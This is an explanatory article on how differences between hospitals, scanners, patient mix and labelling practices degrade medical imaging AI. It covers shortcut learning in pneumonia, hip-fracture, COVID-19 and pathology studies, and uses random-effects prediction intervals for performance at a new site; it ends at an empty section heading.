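# Differences between sites as a hidden distribution shift in medical imaging AI

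## What differs between sites and why the difference goes unseen

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a medical image, such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or an MRI scan, and predicts something about it, such as the chance that it shows a cancer. Developers train a model on past images labelled with an answer, such as a biopsy result or a radiologist's reading, adjusting the model until its predictions match the labels. They then test it on images they held back from training. A good result on that test is evidence of how well the model works on images like those it was trained on, but much weaker evidence of how well it works on images from anywhere else.

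A site is a hospital, clinic or scanner whose data share the same equipment, procedures and patient intake. No two sites produce quite the same data. A distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data its developers built or tested it on. Some shifts are harmless and others ruin the model's predictions, and it is hard to tell which has happened until someone compares the predictions with what the patients turned out to have.

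### What varies

Sites differ in the equipment they use. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial breast-cancer model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three makers. The model scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. Differences between the women probably explain little of this. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history and earlier surgery, the Philips images still scored about ten points lower on average, and radiologists working without AI found at least as many cancers per thousand women on the Philips machines as on the others. A difference like this, caused by equipment, settings or processing rather than by the patients, is called a scanner effect.

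MRI scanners differ in the strength of their magnets, measured in tesla (T). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that learns to outline brain tumours on research scans from a 3 T machine and is then used in clinics with conventional 1.5 T machines, whose images differ in quality.

Two identical machines can produce different pictures. Mammography units pass their raw data through software that sharpens edges and adjusts contrast before a radiologist sees the image, and clinics can choose the settings. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) audited 498 British machines in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, using the settings stored alongside test images. They found seven models of machine, with two to seven software versions in use for each, and radiation doses on Siemens machines from 80% to 150% of the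 standard. One screening centre had image processing that matched no other Siemens machine in the audit. Protocols, the instructions staff follow when they take an image, also vary. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Otology* lists radiation dose, slice thickness and reconstruction kernel (the filter a CT scanner applies when it turns X-ray measurements into a picture) among the differences between institutions.

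In pathology, laboratories stain thin slices of tissue before photographing them. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists the staining protocol among the acquisition factors that can mislead a model. Developers can test for this kind of problem on Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of tissue images whose test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training images (*A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*).

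Sites also differ in case mix, the make-up of their patients by age, severity, other illness and disease frequency. Case mix depends heavily on who refers patients to the site. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At the specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

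Labelling habits vary too, even among experts. Van Calster and colleagues report that when seven radiologists read the same 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, all seven agreed on 52. The organisers had picked half of the images because a model had rated them positive, so agreement on routine X-rays might be higher. Still, models trained on different readers' labels would have learned somewhat different answers.

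### The same differences as probabilities

Let $X$ stand for an image and $Y$ for its label, with 1 for diseased and 0 for healthy. The data of site $s$ follow a joint distribution $P_s(X,Y)$, which gives the frequency of each combination of image and label at that site. It factors in two ways:

$$P_s(X,Y) = P_s(Y \mid X)\,P_s(X) = P_s(X \mid Y)\,P_s(Y)$$

Here $P_s(X)$ is the distribution of images at site $s$, and $P_s(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of disease given an image, which a model is trained to estimate. $P_s(Y)$ is the prevalence, or the share of examined patients who have the disease. $P_s(X \mid Y)$ is the distribution of images among diseased patients or among healthy ones. The types of shift are named after the factor that changes.

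Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ differs between sites while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. A hospital with older patients gets more images of aged lungs, but any given image still carries the same chance of disease. Scanner and protocol differences fit this definition only loosely, though much of the literature, including the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), classes them as covariate shift. If one machine shows ordinary dense tissue at the brightness another machine gives to a tumour, the same pixels carry a different chance of disease at the two sites, so $P(Y \mid X)$ differs too. Castro and colleagues address this by adding a variable $Z$ for the patient's real anatomy, of which the image is only a measurement. They call it population shift when the patients' anatomy differs, and acquisition shift when the same anatomy produces a different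 image.

Under prevalence shift, which many authors call label shift, $P(Y)$ differs between sites and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Sick patients look alike at both sites, but one site has more of them, often because of referral patterns. By Bayes' rule, the chance of disease given an image also differs, so the same shadow on a scan is more likely to be cancer in a clinic where cancer is common.

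Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ that arises because a label means different things at different sites, so the same image would be labelled differently at each. Different grading scales cause it, as does a switch from senior radiologists to trainees. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. They see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labelling changed, and suggest that a hospital may have to relabel some of the images.

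Sites usually differ in several ways at once. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took a model trained at Duke University and tested it on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that makes mammography software. About 80% of the Duke test images came from GE machines, and all of the Emory images came from Hologic machines. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. Malignant cases made up 36 of 78 at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 at iCAD. A single radiologist labelled the Duke images, while several labelled the others. The researchers also suspect that the outside sites had kinds of tumour that the 516 training images did not cover, but they infer this from the poorer results of every model they tried and did not measure it. The model performed worse at the outside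 sites, but because so many factors changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

### AUC, calibration and the threshold

Researchers usually summarise a model by its AUC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a new scanner halved every score.

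A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequency of disease, so about one in ten patients assigned a 10% risk has the disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe a doctor who offers a biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, many men will have unnecessary biopsies, however high its AUC.

To act on a score, a hospital also needs a decision threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert. The threshold determines the sensitivity (the share of diseased patients who get an alert) and the specificity (the share of healthy patients who do not). A threshold that suits one site's scores can be badly wrong for another's.

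Prevalence alone can do a lot of damage. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and write $\pi$ for the prevalence. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

In a specialist clinic with a prevalence of 30%, 3,000 of every 10,000 patients have the disease. The test raises 2,700 correct alerts and 700 false ones, so the PPV is about 79%. In a screening programme with a prevalence of 1%, 100 of every 10,000 people have the disease. The test raises 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so the PPV is about 8%.

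The test has the same AUC in both places, because the AUC compares diseased with healthy people regardless of how many there are of each. Calibration does depend on those numbers, so a model from the clinic that assigns a 79% risk to its alerts would overstate the risk nearly tenfold in the screening programme. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* calls this the "prevalence trap" and notes that most validated algorithms in that field come from single hospitals and artificially balanced datasets.

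Diseased patients often look different from one site to another, although the example assumes they look the same. In the ovarian tumour study, the models had c-statistics of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere, so the two groups of centres differed in more than prevalence.

Whether a test can reveal these problems depends on whose data it uses. Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the sites that developed it. It can catch a model that has memorised quirks of its training patients, but it cannot reveal differences between those sites and others, because the data include no others. External validation, which uses patients from other sites or periods, is a harder test. But testing at one outside hospital shows only how the model performs there, so Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model should be called "externally valid".

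### Why nobody notices

A model returns a score for any image it can process, with no warning if the image is unlike its training data. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three models to outline liver tumours on CT scans of 103 patients, then ran them on scans of 133 patients from outside collections. The training scans contained almost no small tumours, but about a third of the outside scans had them, and the models missed small tumours in roughly two cases out of three. All three models were also poorly calibrated, meaning the confidence they reported was a poor match for how often they were right. Higher confidence did go with better outlines across all the scans, but that is little help to a radiologist looking at a single confident result.

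Checking a model's scores in aggregate does not reliably detect the problem either. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography exams and tested whether the model's outputs differed statistically from before. This caught only 25% of the changes, while most comparisons based on image features caught at least 80%. Even when the outputs do change, a change of scanner and a change in prevalence can affect them in much the same way.

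The true diagnosis would show whether a model works at a given site, but it comes late or never. A woman whose mammogram looks clear does not have a biopsy, so a missed cancer comes to light only when symptoms appear or at a later screening round. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers properly when they evaluated Google's mammography model on British screening data in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Cancers are also rare. In the live part of the study, which ran the model in the background at 12 London screening sites, 9,266 cases included 73 cancers found at screening, or about six per site, which is too few to judge the model at any one site.

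Pooling results across sites gives more precise estimates but can hide poor performance at some of them. Blum and colleagues first applied a single threshold to all three makes of machine. Overall sensitivity was 83.8%, but it was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on Philips, where the model flagged 5.0% of mammograms, compared with 23.5% on Siemens. The Philips sensitivity is based on 35 cancers and could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 81%, but the model clearly gave low scores to mammograms from those machines. The software was licensed for all three makes, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew of the difference beforehand.

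Images can look normal despite differences that affect an AI's performance. Mackenzie and colleagues describe a software upgrade that changed the sharpness of mammograms so slightly that people could hardly see it, after which the AI recalled several times as many women. Other differences are visible in principle, but hospitals may not record them. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports simulations in which performance dropped considerably for patients with other illnesses and for images of only adequate quality, and notes that staff may not routinely assess either.

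An absence of complaints can also mean that the model works. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that a breast-screening model had a sensitivity of 76.9% to 79.9% on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines in one British region. Results varied more between regions than between scanner makers, so sites differ in more than their scanners.

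A gap between sites also differs from drift, which is change over time at one site. A hospital can find a gap by testing a model before switching it on, but that test does not protect against drift. In practice the two occur together, because upgrades reach different machines at different times. Over 14 years, one British physics department found between two and six software versions in use at once on the Hologic machines it tested. In London, Kelly and colleagues set the model's threshold on data from 2016 and deployed the model in 2023. The AUC was 0.98 in both periods, but the model flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with the 3.8% and 5.3% recalled by the first human readers. The team had to change the threshold after about two weeks.

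A model's predictions can also drift away from observed outcomes for years while its AUC stays steady. In 2001, EuroSCORE, a risk score for death after heart surgery, predicted an average mortality of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland, when the observed figure was 4.1%. By 2011, Van Calster and colleagues report, it predicted 7.6% and the observed figure was 2.8%, but its AUC had stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

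## How a model comes to rely on the site instead of the disease

Differences between sites can affect a model during training as well as after it. When the training images come from several sites, and disease is much more common at some of them, a model can improve its predictions by recognising which site an image came from. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, and "shortcut learning" for reliance on such features.

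### How the site gets into the prediction

For a model to rely on the site instead of the disease, its training images must carry some mark of their site, and the site must predict the label.

Medical images contain many marks of the site that produced them. Radiographers place a small metal letter beside the patient to show left or right, and hospitals use different styles of letter in different positions. Images also differ in sharpness, contrast, border brightness and how the hospital's software compresses them. Whenever disease prevalence differs between sites, the site predicts the label.

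Training then connects the two. It adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the training images, and a metal letter that reduces errors counts for as much as a shadow on a lung. Bayes' rule shows how much there is to gain. Let $A$ stand for the signs of disease in an image and $\pi_s$ for the prevalence at site $s$. If diseased patients look alike at every site, and healthy patients do too, then

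$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid A,s)}{P(Y=0\mid A,s)} = \frac{P(A\mid Y=1)}{P(A\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

The left side is the odds of disease. The first factor on the right is the evidence from the patient's body, and the second is the odds of disease at that site before anyone looks at the image. Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia is 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at another. The starting odds are 0.52 and 0.012, a ratio of about 43. If a shadow is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, a patient with that shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital and an 11% chance at the second.

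A model that uses the site makes the best predictions the pooled data allow for images from the two training hospitals, including test images. But it has not learned the prevalence at a third hospital, so its predictions there depend partly on which training hospital the new images resemble. A model that can cut most of its errors by recognising the hospital also has less to gain from learning the subtler signs of the disease.

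### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that this happens in practice. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network run by Indiana University. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

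The researchers trained three versions of a convolutional neural network, a standard image-recognition model, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They copied the design of CheXNet, an existing pneumonia detector, and tested each version on images it had not seen. The AUCs were as follows.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
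|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, much higher than its AUC at any single hospital in the study. Within each of the two hospitals, it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's data, and at Indiana its AUC was only 0.815.

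The jointly trained model's pooled AUC of 0.931 was too high, so the fall to 0.815 at Indiana does not mean the model lost skill. It did better there than either single-hospital model, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the true AUC could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of images from NIH (22,050 of 22,062) and Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388), and for about 96% of Indiana's. The metal letters in the images were a strong clue, but hiding them would not have done much to conceal the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

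The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they went through images by hand.

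### Why the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.86

Scoring every Mount Sinai image 1 and every NIH image 0, regardless of its content, shows how much of the 0.931 could come from the hospital alone.

To get the AUC, compare a random image with pneumonia to a random image without it, and count a tie as half a win. Write TPR for the share of pneumonia images that score 1 and FPR for the share of other images that score 1. The pneumonia image wins outright with probability $\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR})$. The two images tie if both score 1 or both score 0, so

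$$\text{AUC} = \text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR}) + \tfrac12\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big] = \frac{\text{TPR}+1-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

The two hospitals together had 15,868 images with pneumonia, of which 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, so a rule that labels every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia has a true positive rate of 0.915. They had 138,648 images without pneumonia, of which 27,881 came from Mount Sinai, so the rule's false positive rate is 0.201. Its AUC is $(0.915 + 1 - 0.201)/2 = 0.857$. Zech and colleagues ran the same rule on their test images, which had a slightly different mix, and got 0.861.

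The counts also go a long way towards explaining the 0.931. Pick one image with pneumonia and one without, at random. In 73.1% of such pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, so a model that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. In 18.4% of pairs both images come from Mount Sinai, and in 6.8% both come from NIH. There the model needs some medical skill, and its AUCs within the two hospitals were 0.805 and 0.733. In the remaining 1.7% the hospitals are the wrong way round and the model always fails. Together that makes

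$$0.731 \times 1 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 + 0.017 \times 0 \approx 0.929$$

Perfect sorting by hospital plus modest skill within each hospital would produce almost exactly the AUC that the researchers observed, though this does not prove that the real model ranked the images this way.

### Changing only the prevalence

The three hospital systems differed in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, with an overall prevalence of 5%. In the gap described as tenfold, prevalence was 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other. They also used a larger gap.

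| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on pooled test | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal prevalence, the pooled test predicted the Indiana result well. As the gap widened, the pooled AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases and the plausible ranges there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 with equal prevalence, 0.548 to 0.752 with 9% at Mount Sinai). Still, the Indiana AUC was lower in all four unequal sets, which fits the idea that a model learns less about lungs when the hospital alone predicts disease well enough.

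### Hip fractures

Several of the same researchers later tested whether a model would still work if the shortcuts no longer helped. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, the models could predict fracture with an AUC of 0.78, the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. A model given only such facts about the hospital's procedures, and no image, predicted fracture better, with an AUC of 0.89.

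The researchers then changed the test set. For each of the 207 fracture images, they picked a non-fracture image from a similar patient, so that the factors they matched on no longer predicted fracture. Matching on age and sex made little difference, with an AUC of 0.76. Matching also on body mass index, pain and recent falls cut the AUC to 0.67. When they added hospital process variables, including the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52 (plausible range 0.46 to 0.58), close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

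Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their model detected fractures only indirectly. This is a fair reading, but the design made that outcome likely. They took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and compressed its output to the ten combinations of features that varied most between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. That compression, or the earlier shrinking of each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, may have removed most traces of a small fracture line. The training set also had only 572 fractures.

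They ran the same test on another group's hip fracture model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That group, led by William Gale in Australia, used more training images with a higher fracture rate, and first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which removed the edges where markers appear. The test was less strict because there were fewer variables to match on, but a model can still learn a real sign of disease from ordinary hospital data.

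A shortcut can cause harm even at the hospital where the model learned it. A radiologist who sees a high score may add what they know about the patient, such as a recent fall, without realising that the score already reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient facts as though the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from the images and patient facts together.

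### COVID-19

During the pandemic, developers of models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays often took all their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who examined these models, told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that this was "worst-case confounding". Any feature that distinguishes the two collections predicts the label perfectly, so a model can succeed by telling the collections apart.

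DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this set-up. They combined 408 images from a public COVID-19 collection, many cropped from the figures of scientific papers, with 112,120 older images from NIH. They made a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain, hoping that more similar sources would leave less room for shortcuts. They reported that the model trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish one. Using more similar sources did not help, as the model trained on the Spanish dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from that dataset and 0.70 on the first one.

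The researchers then looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a prediction, often highlighted the left/right markers and the edges of the image. To check this, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the prediction, because patients in the positive collection tended to be positioned that way.

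The models may have relied partly on the lungs. Some saliency maps highlighted them, and a separate network trained to turn COVID-negative images into positive ones altered the lungs as well as the markers. But DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Few patients were likely harmed. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent, although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for unclear purposes. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found few clinically viable models a year into the pandemic and names shortcut learning as a major reason.

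How a team assembles its data can affect which shortcuts the data contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers designed to find particular shortcuts. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. They could not do so in three datasets assembled by medical professionals, though those three could still contain other shortcuts.

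### Tissue slides

The same problem occurs in pathology. Many researchers both train and test models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital tissue slides. The hospitals that contributed to it prepared, stained and scanned their slides in different ways. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the contributing hospital for six types of cancer, with AUCs from 0.964 to 0.998. Predicting the hospital from patients' clinical characteristics gave an average AUC of only 0.623, so most of the signal probably came from how hospitals made the slides rather than from who their patients were.

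They then trained models to predict 58 features, such as tumour grade, mutations and survival, and tested them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from the same hospital appeared in both the training and test data. The second test kept all of a hospital's slides on the same side of the split, similar to leave-one-site-out evaluation (training on all sites but one and testing on that one). The AUC was 0.069 lower on average in the second test. Of the 56 features that the models could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC in the second test and 20 were no longer detectable.

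Predictions of genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients showed one of the largest drops, from 0.798 to 0.507. Hospitals serve different populations, so a model that recognises the hospital can predict the ancestry of its patients. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained on other Chicago slides were more likely to predict African ancestry for the hospital's European-ancestry patients, although the test included only three of them.

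Unfamiliar slides could explain part of the drop, since keeping hospitals apart also means testing on hospitals the model has never seen, but they are probably not the main cause. Howard and colleagues found little or no drop for features a pathologist can see, such as tumour grade and the difference between lobular and ductal breast cancer, and unfamiliar slides should have affected those too.

### Shortcut, unfamiliar scanner or different labels

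A model can do worse at a new hospital without having learned a shortcut. It may have learned real signs of disease that look different on the new scanner. Or the new hospital may label its images by another standard, so that a correct prediction counts as an error.

The single-hospital models in the pneumonia study show that it can be hard to tell whether a model relies on the site. A model trained only on NIH images could not learn to use a difference in prevalence between hospitals. Yet its AUC on Mount Sinai's images was 0.695, compared with 0.802 for a model trained at Mount Sinai. On NIH images, the Mount Sinai model's AUC was only 0.033 below the NIH model's. Unfamiliar images could explain both gaps. But the Mount Sinai model could also have learned to use differences between that hospital's departments, which would raise its AUC on Mount Sinai's images and widen the first gap.

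Labelling may also have contributed. Zech and colleagues labelled Mount Sinai's images with software that counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. They also note that most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of patients too ill to go to the radiology department. Its 34.2% pneumonia rate therefore reflects both sicker patients and a looser standard. Labelling differences can create a shortcut because recognising a hospital where pneumonia is labelled more readily improves a model's score, even if the patients are the same everywhere.

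Each explanation can be tested with a different experiment. If the model relies on a shortcut, performance should fall on familiar images once the link between site and label is removed, as it did for hip fractures. If differences in labelling cause the gap, relabelling to a common standard should close it. DeGrave and colleagues tried this with their Spanish positives, which came from laboratory tests and may have included patients with nothing visible on their X-rays. The gap remained when they counted only images in which a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19. It also remained when they used simpler networks. If an unfamiliar scanner causes the gap, the model should fail even on data with no useful shortcut, and training on some images from the new scanner should help.

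Success at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because some shortcuts work in many places. DeGrave and colleagues found that a network could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at new hospitals as well as familiar ones, so a model could pass an external test by using these cues. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube as treatment. A model that detects tubes would score well almost everywhere but miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

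### Whether current models still do this

Recent models still encode a lot of information about where an image came from. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell four widely used chest X-ray datasets apart almost perfectly. In pathology, *Biased data, biased AI* reports that features from a network pretrained on non-medical images predicted with 70% accuracy which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a TCGA slide. Features from a network trained on TCGA reached over 86%.

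Many newer systems rely on a foundation model, a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and reuse for many tasks. The site can be identified from such a model's features, but pretraining is not what puts it there. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) describes tests on brain MRI in which the site could also be identified from two controls, an untrained network and the raw image.

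A model can contain information about the site without using it to make a diagnosis. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) measures the presence of this information and its use separately. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), stronger proof of a shortcut would come from altering the suspected clue, breaking its link with the label, or comparing the same tissue under different imaging conditions.

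In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) used eight methods, including four foundation models, to extract features from 4,167 brain MRI scans in 17 public datasets. For each method, they trained a simple classifier on 16 datasets to identify a scan's sequence, the setting that determines which tissues look bright, and tested it on the one left out. Within a single dataset, accuracy averaged over the sequences was between 84% and 97%. On a new dataset, it fell to between 44% and 55% for six of the eight methods, where guessing would give 25%. The other two, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which were trained on scans of many parts of the body, reached 72% and 69%.

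All eight models could identify the source dataset with an accuracy of 84% to 95%, but that did not explain their failures on new datasets. 3DINO was the best both at identifying the dataset and at naming the sequence in a new one, and removing the information about the dataset did not help. The researchers traced the problem to how the features represented the sequences. If each scan is a point in space, the difference between two sequences is an arrow from one group of points to another. In most of the models, that arrow pointed in different directions in different datasets, so a rule learned on some datasets did not fit the next. The failures look much more like a result of unfamiliar data than of a shortcut. However, the sequence is an obvious property of a scan, and the results for disease may be different.

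Newer evidence from mammography is also somewhat unclear. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images from a Canadian screening programme, where it had an AUC of 0.737. They then added abnormal cases from a Chinese dataset, an American dataset of scanned film, or both, but no normal images from either. The AUC fell to 0.644, 0.640 and 0.620 respectively, and sensitivity at a fixed threshold fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%. A classifier using the same features identified the source of an image almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998).

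The researchers conclude that the added cases pushed the model towards recognising the source instead of the disease. The set-up makes this plausible, since every outside image was abnormal. But a model that relied on the source should then have done extremely well on the test sets that combined outside abnormal cases with the Canadian images, and the AUCs on those sets were only 0.648 to 0.653. The experiment shows that adding mismatched cases can make a model worse, but not that a shortcut was the reason. The outside cases, many of them obvious cancers, may have been poor examples of what a screening programme needs to find.

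The evidence that models still rely on site is stronger in pathology. Luu and Tuchinov describe work by de Jong and colleagues on ten pathology foundation models. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from, and their errors followed features shared by slides from the same centre.

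## How much performance varies across sites

A model may do badly at a new hospital because it relied on a shortcut, or because the scanners or patients there differ from those in its training data. Whatever the cause, a hospital considering the model wants to know how well it will work there. Developers usually report an average over the sites they tested, which can hide poor results at some of them. Statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades when combining results from many hospitals in drug trials and reviews of published studies, and their methods also apply to AI models.

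### The average site and the next site

Suppose researchers test a model at $k$ sites and calculate an AUC at each. The AUCs will differ partly because the model really works better at some sites, and partly by chance, because each result depends on which patients happened to be in the test. A random-effects model separates the two:

$$\hat\theta_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, s_i^2)$$

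Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the AUC measured at site $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the true AUC there, which researchers would measure with unlimited patients. The difference, $\varepsilon_i$, is due to chance, and its typical size $s_i$ is the standard error at that site. The average true AUC across sites is $\mu$. The between-site variance is $\tau^2$, and its square root $\tau$ is the typical distance between a site's true AUC and that average. Testing more patients at each site reduces $s_i$ but does not change $\tau$.

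A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. A 95% prediction interval is the range in which the true AUC of a new site should fall 95% of the time. Write $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\tau$ for the estimates of $\mu$ and $\tau$, and SE for the standard error of $\hat\mu$:

$$\text{confidence interval: } \hat\mu \pm t \cdot \text{SE} \qquad\qquad \text{prediction interval: } \hat\mu \pm t\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

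The multiplier $t$ is close to 2 when there are many sites and larger when there are few. It usually comes from the $t$-distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom. The prediction interval is wider than the confidence interval for the average because it adds the variance between sites to the variance of the estimated average.

In a hypothetical example, a model has an average AUC of 0.85 across ten hospitals. The measured AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the standard error at each hospital is 0.03. The measured variance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, and chance accounts for $0.03^2 = 0.0009$ of it. The remaining variance, between hospitals, is $\hat\tau^2 = 0.0016$, so $\hat\tau = 0.04$. The standard error of the average is $0.05/\sqrt{10} = 0.016$, and $t$ is 2.31. The confidence interval for the average is $0.85 \pm 0.04$. The prediction interval for a new hospital is $0.85 \pm 2.31 \times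 \sqrt{0.0016 + 0.00025}$, or $0.85 \pm 0.10$. The same calculation for 100 hospitals gives the second row below.

| Hospitals tested | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for the next hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.93 |

With ten times as many hospitals, the researchers would know the average almost exactly, but the next hospital's result would be nearly as hard to predict as before. A list of results by site also makes a model's performance look more variable than it is. In the example, if the AUCs follow a bell curve, about 16% of the measured AUCs will be below 0.80, but only about 11% of the true ones will be.

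The prediction interval relies on the strong assumption that the next site comes from the same pool as the tested sites, which is doubtful if those were university hospitals and the next one is a rural clinic. With only five or six sites, the estimate of $\tau$ is very uncertain and can be zero by chance. Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, analysts often do the calculation on a transformed scale and convert the result back, which makes the interval lopsided.

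### A COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts

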